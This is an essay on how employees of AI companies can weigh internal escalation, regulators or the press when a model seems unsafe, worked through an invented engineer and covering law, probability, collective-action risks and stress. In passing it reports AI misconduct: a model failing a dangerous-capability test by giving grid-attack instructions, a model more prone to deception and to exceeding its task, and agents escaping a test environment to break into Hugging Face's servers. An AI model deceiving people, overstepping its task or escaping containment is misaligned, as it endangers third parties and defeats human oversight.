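# Choosing between internal escalation, a regulator and the press when an AI system seems unsafe

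## The three routes and why AI cases are hard

Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies sometimes conclude that a system the company is building or selling is dangerous. They can raise the concern inside the company, or take it to a public authority or to the press and the public. Other industries have had laws on this choice for decades. The choice became prominent in AI in the autumn of 2026, when a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning and OpenAI fired three safety researchers for reasons the two sides dispute.

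In this invented case, Ines, an engineer at a Californian AI company, prepares new models for release. Thirty days before a launch, she reads in a shared log that the model has failed a dangerous-capability test by giving a beginner working instructions for breaking into the control systems of a power grid. The launch date has not moved. She does not know whether the safety team has repeated the test, whether anyone has added safeguards since, or whether the executives who chose the date have seen the result. Tom, a contractor from a testing firm, ran the test and knows more about it than she does.

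### Where a concern can go

Internal escalation means taking a concern beyond ordinary discussion to a manager, a compliance team, an anonymous line, a safety committee or the board. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, the compliance team reviews safety concerns with technical experts and can then pass them to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

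These people can change a launch date, which outsiders rarely can. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with the decision but objected that a private company had made it alone.

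An internal report is also the easiest to withdraw. If the safety team shows Ines a second test that finds no problem, she can drop the matter, and nothing confidential will have left the company. Her employer will still know that she raised it, unless she used an anonymous reporting line.

Contacting a regulator means reporting to a public body with legal powers or oversight duties, such as an attorney general, a securities regulator, the EU AI Office or a legislature. OpenAI tells its staff that they may do this at any time without notifying the company. Officials can investigate, and in some cases prosecute, but they generally need a statute that covers the matter. They can also be slow compared with a product launch. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's general law on whistleblowers, gives an authority three months to tell the person what it is doing about a report,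 or six in justified cases. Ines's model could have been on sale for two months by then. She could stop cooperating with the authority, but she could not take back what she had told it, and it might pass the information to other agencies. The information would at least stay with officials who have to keep it confidential.

Press disclosure means giving information to journalists or publishing it oneself, by name or anonymously. Readers and reporters cannot order a company to do anything, but they can ask it questions and put pressure on people who do have power, sometimes very fast. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed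 with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Once a statement has spread that far, nobody can take it back, even by deleting the post.

A post like Coxon's is public disclosure even though no journalist was involved. The EU directive defines public disclosure as making information on breaches available in the public domain, and its preamble includes going directly to the public through online platforms or social media. If Ines described the failed test under a false name in a short thread for two hundred followers, her legal position would be the same as if she had given the log to a newspaper. A post can feel like a conversation with colleagues, so it is easy to miss that it counts as public disclosure, which the law protects less readily than the other routes.

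The routes overlap in places. OpenAI counts Congress among the outside authorities its staff may approach, whereas the EU preamble lists elected officials alongside the media. A public hearing has elements of both the regulator and press routes, such as the one where Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council in October 2026, according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). People can also send the same document by more than one route. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired sent a letter to the company's leadership and then posted it on social media, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

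Most people raise a concern internally first. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that they usually raise it informally, more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before they approach the media or legislators. Reporters mostly meet people whom the internal channels failed, so this is weak evidence of how often those channels work.

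### What sets AI cases apart

Whistleblower laws often protect only reports of a broken law, and much of what worries AI staff is legal. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and a partner think tank, notes that only a few US states also protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger to public health and safety". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study for the state's governor, notes that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and create a clear risk without violating any existing law, an example very close to Ines's case. California has since partly closed that gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025, but late amendments narrowed the group of people it protects, according to *California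 AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

Ines's evidence is a few lines in a log. To interpret them, an official would have to know what the test measures, how often a harmless model fails it by chance, and whether safeguards in the finished product would block the same request. Ganz and Koch doubt that many people outside the companies understand the technology this well, and they want every agency that receives AI reports to have access to technical experts. OpenAI similarly calls resolving safety concerns a "high context endeavor" that staff often do best in normal discussion. That is probably true, but it also suits the company's interests.

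Few people hold such evidence, which makes a leaker easier to identify. If fifteen employees can open the log, the company has only fifteen people to suspect. Outsiders cannot always discover the danger by using the product, because some risks arise while a model is still running only inside the company. In November 2026, for example, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which relayed reporting by Axios.

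Insiders also face financial pressure. AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity, which typically vests (becomes the employee's own) only after a set period at the company. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it from equity, or very roughly $245,000 to $317,000. These figures depend on who chooses to report, so they indicate only the rough scale.

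Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). He offered this as proof that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably with their stock already vested. An engineer in Ines's position might ask whether she can afford to speak before her next vesting date, but the launch will not be postponed until then. Ganz and Koch think a court would probably let a wrongly dismissed employee recover lost equity, but the statutes do not explicitly provide for this, and she would have to win a lawsuit first.

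Suppose also that Ines is not a US citizen and that her employer sponsors her visa. Dismissal would then threaten her right to stay in the country as well as her income. Ganz and Koch describe non-citizens as a large proportion of the AI workforce, without giving a number. They add that someone who has to leave the country will find it harder to pursue a claim for retaliation, which is any harm done to a person at work for raising a concern. They propose letting these workers stay temporarily where there is reasonable cause to believe the reported conduct took place.

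Safety researchers have a stranger problem, because raising risks is their job. Lawyers call this duty speech, and US states do not protect it consistently. An employer can argue that a researcher who reported a danger was merely doing assigned work, and so never made a protected disclosure, the kind of report for which the law forbids punishment. (SB 53 leans the other way. It chiefly protects staff responsible for dealing with the gravest risks, which may leave Ines out.)

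The dismissals at OpenAI show that talking to an outside evaluator can be both part of a researcher's job and a possible leak of company information. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, said the company told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also reported OpenAI's side. The company said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI gave no more detail, so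 outsiders have no good way to decide between the accounts.

Contractors such as Tom are in an even weaker position. AI companies have outside contractors do some of their risk testing, and they may see a failure before any employee does. OpenAI asks its extended workforce to report to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. Tom's employer presumably wants another contract from the company whose model he tested. Bommasani and colleagues treated the protection of contractors as a central open question, since wider coverage brings more accountability but requires developers to build more reporting channels. The European Union has settled this question in its directive, which covers the self-employed, people who work for contractors and subcontractors, and former staff. If the model broke EU law, Tom could be protected in Dublin but might not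 be in San Francisco.

### Four kinds of concern

"The model is unsafe" can mean several different things, and the right recipient depends on which one the insider has in mind.

The simplest case is a broken law, because some authority exists to enforce it and can act even if the company disagrees. Internal escalation may still be quicker, particularly where managers did not realise they were breaking the law.

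Staff may find that their company has broken a public commitment. OpenAI lists failure to comply with its Preparedness Framework, its published safety policy, among the concerns staff should raise. A board or safety committee is well placed to judge whether a commitment has been broken, since it can compare the promise with internal records. Journalists can use the same comparison, and readers need little technical knowledge to follow it. Breaking a commitment can also be illegal. SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and a securities regulator may take an interest if the promise misled investors.

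In an unreported incident, something has gone wrong and the company has not told the people who need to know. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but if it hadn't, an employee who knew about it would have had information that Hugging Face needed to secure its servers and that other developers could have used. Bommasani and colleagues explain that such information matters beyond one company because different models often share the same weakness, and a method for getting around one model's safeguards may work on many others. The natural recipient is a body that collects incident reports and can warn others. In aviation, NASA has for years run a confidential reporting system of this kind for the US aviation regulator.

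The last kind, a disagreement about acceptable risk, is the hardest to match to a route. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to cut corners later. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. So the two men seem to have differed less over the facts than over what to do about them. A regulator has little to enforce here. The people who can change the outcome are those who set the level of risk, meaning executives and the board, or legislators and voters if a country wants to take the decision away from them.

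OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If it was, the company says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonably sensible advice for ordinary work, but it carries less weight when the people who bear the risk had no part in the debate, which was roughly Jackson's complaint about Astra.

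Ines can't yet tell which kind of concern she has. If her company has publicly promised to hold back any model that fails this test, the launch would break that commitment and, in California, probably a law. If the executives have studied the result and decided the safeguards are good enough, she may simply disagree with them about risk. If the model reached a real power company's network during the test, there has been an incident, and someone outside the company may need to know today. If Tom's firm has since found a mistake in the scoring, the model never failed the test.

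## Judging the concern on partial information

Before Ines decides whom to tell, she can sort what she knows by how she came to know it. She has seen for herself that the log records the model failing a test and that the launch date has not changed. She has only heard that the instructions would work against a real power grid, since she did not run the test and is relying on whoever scored it. She has inferred that nobody is dealing with the problem, and this frightens her most although she has the least evidence for it.

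These categories are easy to confuse in conversation. Suppose a colleague tells Ines that the leadership "knows and doesn't care". The colleague may have watched an executive read the test result, or may be guessing, and "doesn't care" is an inference either way. If Ines repeats the remark to Tom, he will take it as a fact from inside the company. She can guard against this by noting who told her what, and by asking the colleague how he knows.

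### What an insider cannot see

Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reports that technology companies increasingly keep information in separate silos, so one employee rarely sees the whole of a possible harm. In Ines's company, another team may have built a filter that blocks questions about industrial control systems before they reach the model. That filter would not appear in a log of tests on the model alone. The board or a safety committee may have discussed the result and put off its decision until next week, which would leave the launch date unchanged for now. The company may also have reported the result to a government agency in confidence, so that only a few lawyers and executives know.

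The information Ines lacks could also be bad news. The model may have failed a second test, or an executive may have asked for a summary that left out the first. So she should not relax merely because she probably doesn't know everything, but she does have good reason to ask. A manager who can't reveal what the board discussed can often still say whether it discussed the matter.

### A worked estimate

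Ines can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, to work out how much each new clue should change her belief. This depends on how much more likely the clue is if her fear is true than if it is false. Every number in this example is assumed.

Before reading the log, Ines would have put the chance that her company was ignoring a serious danger at 10%. If it is ignoring one, the chance of her seeing a failed test and an unchanged schedule, as she did, is 80%. If it isn't, the chance is still 20%, since a safety team can fix a problem without changing the schedule.

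She then writes to the launch owner, the manager responsible for the release, and asks whether anyone has repeated the test. If the company is ignoring the danger, she has a 70% chance of getting no answer. If it isn't, the chance is still 25%, because busy people leave messages unanswered. Any answer she does get is a good one, describing a second test or a new safeguard. The table shows how these steps turn out for 1,000 imaginary launches.

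| What Ines knows | Company ignoring the danger | Company not ignoring it | Chance that it is ignoring the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Failed test, date unmoved | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| The same, and no answer | 56 | 45 | 55% |
| The same, and a good answer | 24 | 135 | 15% |

On these numbers, the odds are still about two to one that the company is not ignoring the danger, even though the log entry looked damning. A reassuring reply does not remove her concern entirely, because a manager who is ignoring a danger could also write one. If the reply links to the second test, she can open it and check.

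The same calculation is quicker in odds. She starts at 1 to 9. The log entry is four times as likely if her fear is true (80% against 20%), which makes the odds 4 to 9. Silence is 2.8 times as likely if her fear is true (70% against 25%), which makes the odds 11.2 to 9, a probability of 55%.

Multiplying assumes that the two clues are independent given whether the company is ignoring the danger, and they may not be. Suppose the legal department has told everyone working on the launch to keep test results out of shared logs and emails. That instruction would explain both why Ines found no second test and why nobody answered her, so the silence would add little and her estimate should stay near 31%. Counting the same evidence twice is a similar mistake. If a colleague who has read the same log tells Ines about the failed test, and she treats this as new evidence of equal strength, her estimate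 will rise from 31% to 64% even though she has learned nothing.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 2% instead of 10%, the log and the silence together raise Ines's estimate to only 19%. With a prior of 30%, they raise it to 83%. The 55% is therefore too uncertain to treat as a measurement. The exercise is more useful for finding which assumption is most worth checking. Ines can check one herself by looking through the logs of earlier launches that turned out well. If 60% of them also show a failed test and an unmoved date, this log entry should raise her estimate from 10% to only 13%.

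There is no set probability at which an employee should report a concern. Even a 15% chance that her company is ignoring a danger to a power grid is enough reason to ask another question. The legal standard that Ganz and Koch recommend does not require certainty either, only that a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe the same.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Evidence that is about equally likely whether a belief is true or false should hardly change anyone's mind, even if there is a lot of it. This was the main weakness in the case Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, made publicly in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences.

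Google had asked Lemoine to find out whether LaMDA showed prejudice, for example against particular religions. He kept talking to it about religion out of personal interest until one day, he told NPR, "it told me it had a soul" (Michigan Public, *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'*, 2022). He and a collaborator then wrote up an interview with the chatbot for their colleagues. At the start of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (2022), Lemoine conceded that nobody could yet say definitively whether it was.

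Near the beginning of the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. Later he told it that the conversation was meant to convince more engineers that it was a person. He also marked several of his own prompts as edited. A chatbot trained on human conversation tends to go along with prompts like these whether or not it feels anything, so LaMDA's agreement was very weak evidence that it was sentient.

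The transcript even contained signs that LaMDA's descriptions of itself were unreliable. Lemoine said it often described doing things he knew it had not done, such as being in a classroom. When LaMDA offered variables in its code as proof of its emotions, he replied that nobody knew how to find feelings among the billions of numbers in a neural network.

Hardly anyone disputed that LaMDA had produced these sentences, but people disagreed about what followed from them. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, found AI researchers agreed that Lemoine was wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, compared the effect to seeing a face in the moon. Margaret Mitchell, an AI researcher, wrote that such systems imitate how people express intentions without having any. Google had fired Mitchell, according to Engadget's *Google fires researcher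 who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, so she did not share the company's obvious interest in rejecting the claim. Lemoine himself wrote that there was no scientific evidence on whether LaMDA was sentient because sentience has no accepted scientific definition, according to Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022). That comes close to admitting that no transcript could have settled the question.

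*LaMDA Comes Alive?* recounts that before the story became public, Lemoine gave Google his argument and nine transcribed conversations, hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist, and spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee. Lemoine said that a vice president laughed at him. Google said it had told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. The company put him on leave in early June 2022 for breaching confidentiality. The Washington Post published his story on 11 June (Tiku, 2022, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*), and his transcript spread widely online. In July Google fired him and called his claims "wholly unfounded", according to Israel Hayom's *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022).

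Ines is in a better position, because somebody can repeat her test and get a result that both sides would have to take seriously. Lemoine could also have made a narrower claim that his evidence did support, that LaMDA talks as if it had feelings and some people will believe it. Mitchell warned that more people would perceive consciousness in such systems over time.

### When many people could speak

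Google said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA, and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. The company was defending itself, but its remark illustrates a general problem. When hundreds of people look at the same ambiguous evidence, the person who goes public is likely to be the one with the most extreme interpretation.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that publishing a document would do more harm than good, and that each of n people who hold it independently has a probability p of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that all of them judge correctly is (1−p)^n, so the chance that at least one publishes is 1−(1−p)^n. With a 5% error rate, that chance rises from 5% for one person to 64% for 20 people.

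In this model, the group publishes too readily because one person's mistake is enough to cause publication, even though nobody is selfish or more inclined to overestimate the benefits than to underestimate them. Auctions have a similar problem called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the item's value.

The formula assumes that people make mistakes independently. Twenty engineers reading the same misleading log might all make the same mistake, and if they were always wrong together, the chance would fall back to 5%. Real groups are presumably somewhere between these two cases.

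Bostrom and colleagues' most direct remedy is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Ines can do this with colleagues who already have access to the log. If people cannot talk, each can suppose that everyone else has looked at the matter and decided against acting, and ask whether acting still seems right. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much extra caution this requires. In a model where the typical error in a person's estimate is 1 unit, someone alone should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* likewise argues that the curse afflicts people who act on their first estimate, and that someone who allows for it can largely escape it.

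People can also defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, including an imagined vote among everyone who could act. Whistleblowing is a difficult case for this argument, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with access presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so Ellsberg would have lost an imagined vote among those officials. Bostrom and colleagues reply that unilateral acts that turned out well may be easier to remember, and that the vote could include outsiders whom the decision affects. They also concede that where something else already holds people back from acting alone, deferring to the group can make matters worse.

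The last reply matters most in an AI company, where unvested equity, and sometimes visas, already hold staff back. It isn't clear whether such a company has too many disclosures or too few, and the formula can't determine which. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* also points out that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. A manager who mentions it to Ines is therefore not neutral, though he may be right.

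### When everyone leaves it to others

The same arithmetic can also leave a real danger unreported. Suppose five people know about the danger and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A larger group is more likely to report it if its members remain as willing to speak. But if ten people know, and each is half as likely to report because they expect someone else to, the chance of silence is 60%, about the same as with five.

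Ines therefore can't assume that somebody has raised the failed test just because fifteen people can open the log. She can write to the launch owner and ask. If three others have already written to him, he will only have spent a few minutes reading her message.

This difference in harm makes the curse more serious for irreversible steps. If twenty engineers all raise a needless internal alarm, the safety team only loses an afternoon explaining the second test. But if one of them needlessly publishes the log, the other nineteen cannot undo it, however good their judgement was. If the log includes the model's instructions for attacking a power grid, publishing it might cause the harm that Ines wants to prevent. Bostrom and colleagues find that the curse also applies to reversible steps, but less severely.

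Holding back usually keeps the choice open, since Ines can publish next week what she does not publish today. But waiting is risky here, because the launch is thirty days away and may also be hard to reverse. If the company released the model for download, it could never recall the copies. So she has good reason to ask her low-risk questions now, while the answers can still make a difference, and to require much stronger evidence before taking an irreversible step. Stress will make it harder for her to keep these two standards separate.

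### Learning more without disclosing secrets

Suppose the launch owner does not answer, and Ines wants an outside view before she goes further. Asking an expert she knows could reveal both her employer and her concern. AIWI, the non-profit behind Ganz and Koch's guide, runs a free service called Third Opinion for people in this position. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched the service in December 2024 (OAISIS, *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments*, 2024). *Launching Third Opinion* reports that the founders had spoken with more than 50 people in the field over about a year and concluded that insiders often could not find out whether their concerns were well founded.

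The insider submits a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and leaves out anything confidential or identifying. Staff help refine the question, usually in an anonymous call, then look for independent experts and pass the answers back. AIWI's *Third Opinion* includes an example about an employee whose company does not publish its model test results. He first asks whether his lab should publish them. After the call, he asks under what circumstances a lab should publish and what other leading labs have done publicly. An expert can answer these questions without knowing where he works.

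Ines might ask the expert what a careful developer would do after one failed test of this kind, and how often it could do that without delaying the launch. The answer would help her check her 20% figure for the chance of seeing a failed test and an unchanged launch date when nothing is wrong. If the expert thought 5% more realistic, the log entry alone would raise her estimate that something is wrong to 64%. The expert can't tell her whether her own company has repeated the test.

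Answers can take several weeks (about three in AIWI's example), and Ines has thirty days. AIWI doesn't guarantee that it will find an expert or that the expert will be right. Ines's question has to be specific enough to avoid a generic answer, but too much detail may point to the few people who could have asked it. AIWI suggests imagining a well-informed teammate reading the question. It deletes conversations after 21 days without activity, but *Launching Third Opinion* warns that a court could force it to hand over anything it has not yet deleted. This is a good reason not to include any secrets in the question.

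While Third Opinion helps with missing expertise, an information escrow helps people who fear being the only one to speak. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, proposed it mainly for sexual harassment, where victims often stay silent because they do not know whether there are others. A person deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only after receiving a set number of matching allegations. Depositors do not know whether they are the first. This protects them, and it makes later allegations more credible because the people making them could not have copied an accusation they had never heard.

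Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers, has run a service called the Safe since January 2025, where technology and government workers can deposit concerns, according to TIME. The Safe accepts fragments, so depositors do not need to have the whole story or know whether their concern is valid. The contents are encrypted and only Psst's legal team can decrypt them, but the company's name and the area of work stay readable so that the team can look for matches. A depositor can ask for a lawyer straight away or only if someone else deposits a related concern. For immediate requests, Psst aims to arrange a meeting within five days. Psst does not tell matched depositors who the other person is unless both agree.

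People who file reports still have to trust Psst's lawyers with the key. ASML's *Identity verification and collective safety with Psst* describes prototype software, built by a Harvard lab, that would reduce this dependence. The software splits each encrypted report into fragments on separate servers, which release them only once enough reports about the same company and type of issue have arrived.

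Holding reports in escrow until two match reduces the unilateralist's curse, because one person's mistake is no longer enough to cause disclosure. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of wrongly favouring disclosure, the chance that at least two do is 26%, compared with 64% for at least one. But requiring a match also makes it more likely that a real problem stays hidden, unless people become more willing to come forward. If five people each have a 10% chance of reporting, the chance that at least two do is only 8%, compared with 41% for at least one. If the safety of the escrow raised each person's chance to 30%, the chance of a match would be 47%.

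Ayres and Unkovic acknowledge that escrows have weaknesses. Some deposits, which they call "orphaned", never find a match. An escrow can also attract people who would otherwise have complained directly, so Ayres and Unkovic want depositors to keep the right to go ahead alone. Matching is difficult when two reports about the same person or company differ greatly in seriousness. An escrow is also useful only where several people are likely to know of the wrongdoing.

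Fourteen people besides Ines can open the log. If each has a 2% chance of using the same escrow before the launch, she has about a 25% chance of a match. Unlike two victims of the same harasser, who each have a separate experience to report, two engineers who have read the same log share one piece of evidence. Ines would learn from a match that someone else is worried, but not whether Tom's firm scored the test correctly. A deposit is also a bigger step than a question to Third Opinion, because it can put company information in outsiders' hands. If she uses Psst at all, she would probably do better to ask for the lawyer at once than to wait for a match that may come after the launch.

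## How stress affects the decision

Ines sensibly plans to ask questions early and to require much stronger evidence before doing anything she can't undo. But she may have to follow this plan while sleeping badly, worrying about her visa and avoiding the launch owner in the corridor. Psychologists have run many experiments on decisions under stress, and other researchers have studied whistleblowers' health. Very little work connects the two, so most of what follows about Ines's decision is inference.

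### Stress in the laboratory

In an experiment from the 1980s, 101 undergraduates solved decision problems on a computer with no time limit. Some faced a stressor they could control, some faced one they could not, and the rest faced none. Both stressed groups were more likely than the unstressed group to answer before looking at all the options, and they went through the options less systematically. Being able to control the stressor made no difference.

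Stress may reduce the mental capacity people need to compare options. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis, found that acute stress impairs working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of looking at a problem.

Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) tested harder decisions in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*. Their 42 participants, mostly students, each came to the laboratory twice. In one session they gave a job-interview speech and did difficult mental arithmetic in front of two observers, a standard way of causing stress. In the other they did an easier version unobserved. After each, they attempted 72 puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight items with weights and values, and participants had to decide whether any combination would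 reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. They had up to 40 seconds per puzzle and earned 70 Australian cents for each correct answer.

Higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol were associated with worse decisions, and the largest losses came when participants were both stressed and short of time. The researchers noticed this combination only after looking at the data, so it needs a separate test. *Stressed and rushed?*, their summary for general readers in Pursuit, makes the stronger claim that stress alone had little or no effect until time pressure was added. Ines also has a deadline, but her thirty days before launch are very different from the 40 seconds in the study.

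It is less clear whether stress makes people reckless. A 2016 meta-analysis by Starcke and Brand covered 32 studies with 1,829 participants and found that people under stress were more likely to make risky decisions, though the size of the effect depended on the study's design. But in *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, a later brain-imaging study, stressed participants more often preferred a certain win to a gamble. Stress doesn't reliably make people impatient either. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies and found no consistent change in people's willingness to wait for a larger reward. In any case, it is hard to say which of Ines's options is the risky one, because she could lose her job if she publishes the log and leave a power grid exposed if she keeps quiet.

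In the closest thing to an experiment on reporting wrongdoing, 65 people were uninvolved third parties to an offence. They could give up something of their own to help the victim or punish the offender. The 33 people whom the experimenters had stressed beforehand helped the victim more than the others did. This is mildly encouraging, but none of the participants had to accuse an employer.

All of these experiments resemble the evening after Ines reads the log much more than the months of conflict that might follow. The mock interview lasts 15 minutes, and cortisol stays high for about an hour afterwards. Doroc and colleagues' participants were 21 on average, and the researchers excluded anyone going through a stressful period, which would presumably rule out most whistleblowers. No ethics committee would let a researcher impose a year of isolation and money worries on volunteers. The laboratory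 results therefore can't show whether such a year would impair judgement far more than a mock interview does, or whether people would partly adapt to it.

### Whistleblowers' health

Studies of whistleblowers cover the longer period, but they measure health, not the quality of decisions. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) describes interviews with 26 of the 42 whistleblowers identified in 17 American fraud cases. The cases took 4.9 years on average. Thirteen interviewees reported stress-related health problems, including panic attacks, insomnia, migraines and shingles. All 26 eventually received a share of the money recovered, so the sample excludes whistleblowers whose cases failed, who may well have fared worse.

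Many people of working age sleep badly or have migraines, so the figure of half needs a comparison. *Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers* (van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues, 2018) used standard questionnaires to compare 27 Dutch whistleblowers, who had reported misconduct outside their organisations, with other groups. Severe general mental health problems affected 44% of the whistleblowers and 7% of 135 people matched for sex, age, education and family situation. After adjustment, the whistleblowers' odds of such problems were about ten times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 4 to 25.

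The rate was 34% among people with work disabilities and 24% among cancer patients. Van der Velden and colleagues concluded that whistleblowers and cancer patients were equally at risk, because the difference was not statistically significant after they adjusted for age and other characteristics. But the study included only 27 whistleblowers, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

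In the study, 85% of the whistleblowers had severe symptoms on at least one of five scales, covering anxiety, depression, distrust of others, fear of public places and poor sleep. *The hidden mental health burden of corruption in healthcare*, a later review, repeats this figure, but it is less alarming than it sounds. A score counts as severe if it falls in the worst fifth of the general population, so 20% of the public qualifies on each scale. If the scales were unrelated, 67% of the public would qualify on at least one. They are surely related, since anxious people often sleep badly, so the true figure is between 20% and 67%. The result for a stricter cutoff is more convincing, because 48% of the whistleblowers scored in the worst twentieth on at least one scale, compared with between 5% and 23% of the public by the same reasoning.

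The study recruited whistleblowers through two Dutch support bodies. People who have recovered have less reason to stay in touch with these bodies, so the sample may overrepresent those who are still unwell. Nobody measured the whistleblowers' health before they reported. Van der Velden and colleagues think it highly unlikely that over 80% already had health problems then, which is reasonable, although some probably did. People who reported before 2012 were in no better health than those who reported later, so the problems seem to last.

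### Discovery and retaliation

Ines is already under stress, although nobody has retaliated against her. To separate the harm of discovering wrongdoing from the harm of being punished for reporting it, researchers need to study people who discovered wrongdoing and kept quiet. *Reporting misconduct* (McDonald, 1999), a thesis on nurses in Western Australia, included 25 who had kept quiet and 70 who had reported.

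Nurses who had reported and nurses who had stayed silent both had physical and emotional problems. Those who had reported suffered severe professional reprisals, but those who had stayed silent suffered few consequences at work, so the silent nurses' symptoms must have had some other cause, such as the discovery itself or regret at having done nothing. McDonald concluded that silence may bring more guilt and feelings of unworthiness than speaking up. Only 100 of the 500 nurses who received the questionnaire returned it, and those with painful memories may have been the most eager to answer, so the study can't show how common such problems are.

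Kesselheim and colleagues' interviews suggest that conflict with an employer adds a good deal more stress. Four of their 26 whistleblowers were outsiders who had come across the fraud in the normal course of business. They too went through years of litigation, but none reported health problems like the insiders'. All 13 people with such problems were therefore among the 22 insiders, a rate of 59%. If outsiders had the same rate, the chance that none of the four would have such problems is about 3%. But four people is a very small sample, and discovering fraud at one's own company may be more upsetting than discovering it elsewhere.

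Stress affects when Ines should make her hardest choices. When she decides whether to ask the safety team about the test, she will be worried but will still have her job, colleagues and normal duties. If she later has to decide whether to go to a newspaper, her manager may already have moved her to another team, and she may be angry about how the company has treated her as well as afraid of the model. That decision is harder to reverse, and she would probably be making it in a worse state of mind.

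### How the choice could go wrong

The undergraduates' experiment most directly suggests the mistake of acting too soon. After three days without a reply from the launch owner, Ines might feel that she has to choose between posting the log and staying silent. She would have overlooked the safety team, the anonymous line, the board committee, a lawyer and a regulator, all of which she could easily have listed a week earlier.

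Stress might also lead her to tell the wrong person. In *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues (2026) put 121 young adults through a group version of the mock interview. The participants then played games for money, first with peers and then with members of the jury that had just judged them. On average, they chose to trust peers 2.5 times out of four and jury members 2.0 times.

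Suppose Ines has a tense meeting with the launch owner and phones a friend at a rival AI company that evening. Even if her friend is trustworthy, Ines has given a competitor's employee confidential information. She may also avoid the launch owner, who is the person most likely to know whether anyone repeated the test. The call would be a mistake whether or not stress prompted it. Oswald and colleagues had no unstressed group for comparison, and participants with stronger stress reactions did not favour peers more, so people may trust peers more than judges even when they are not under stress.

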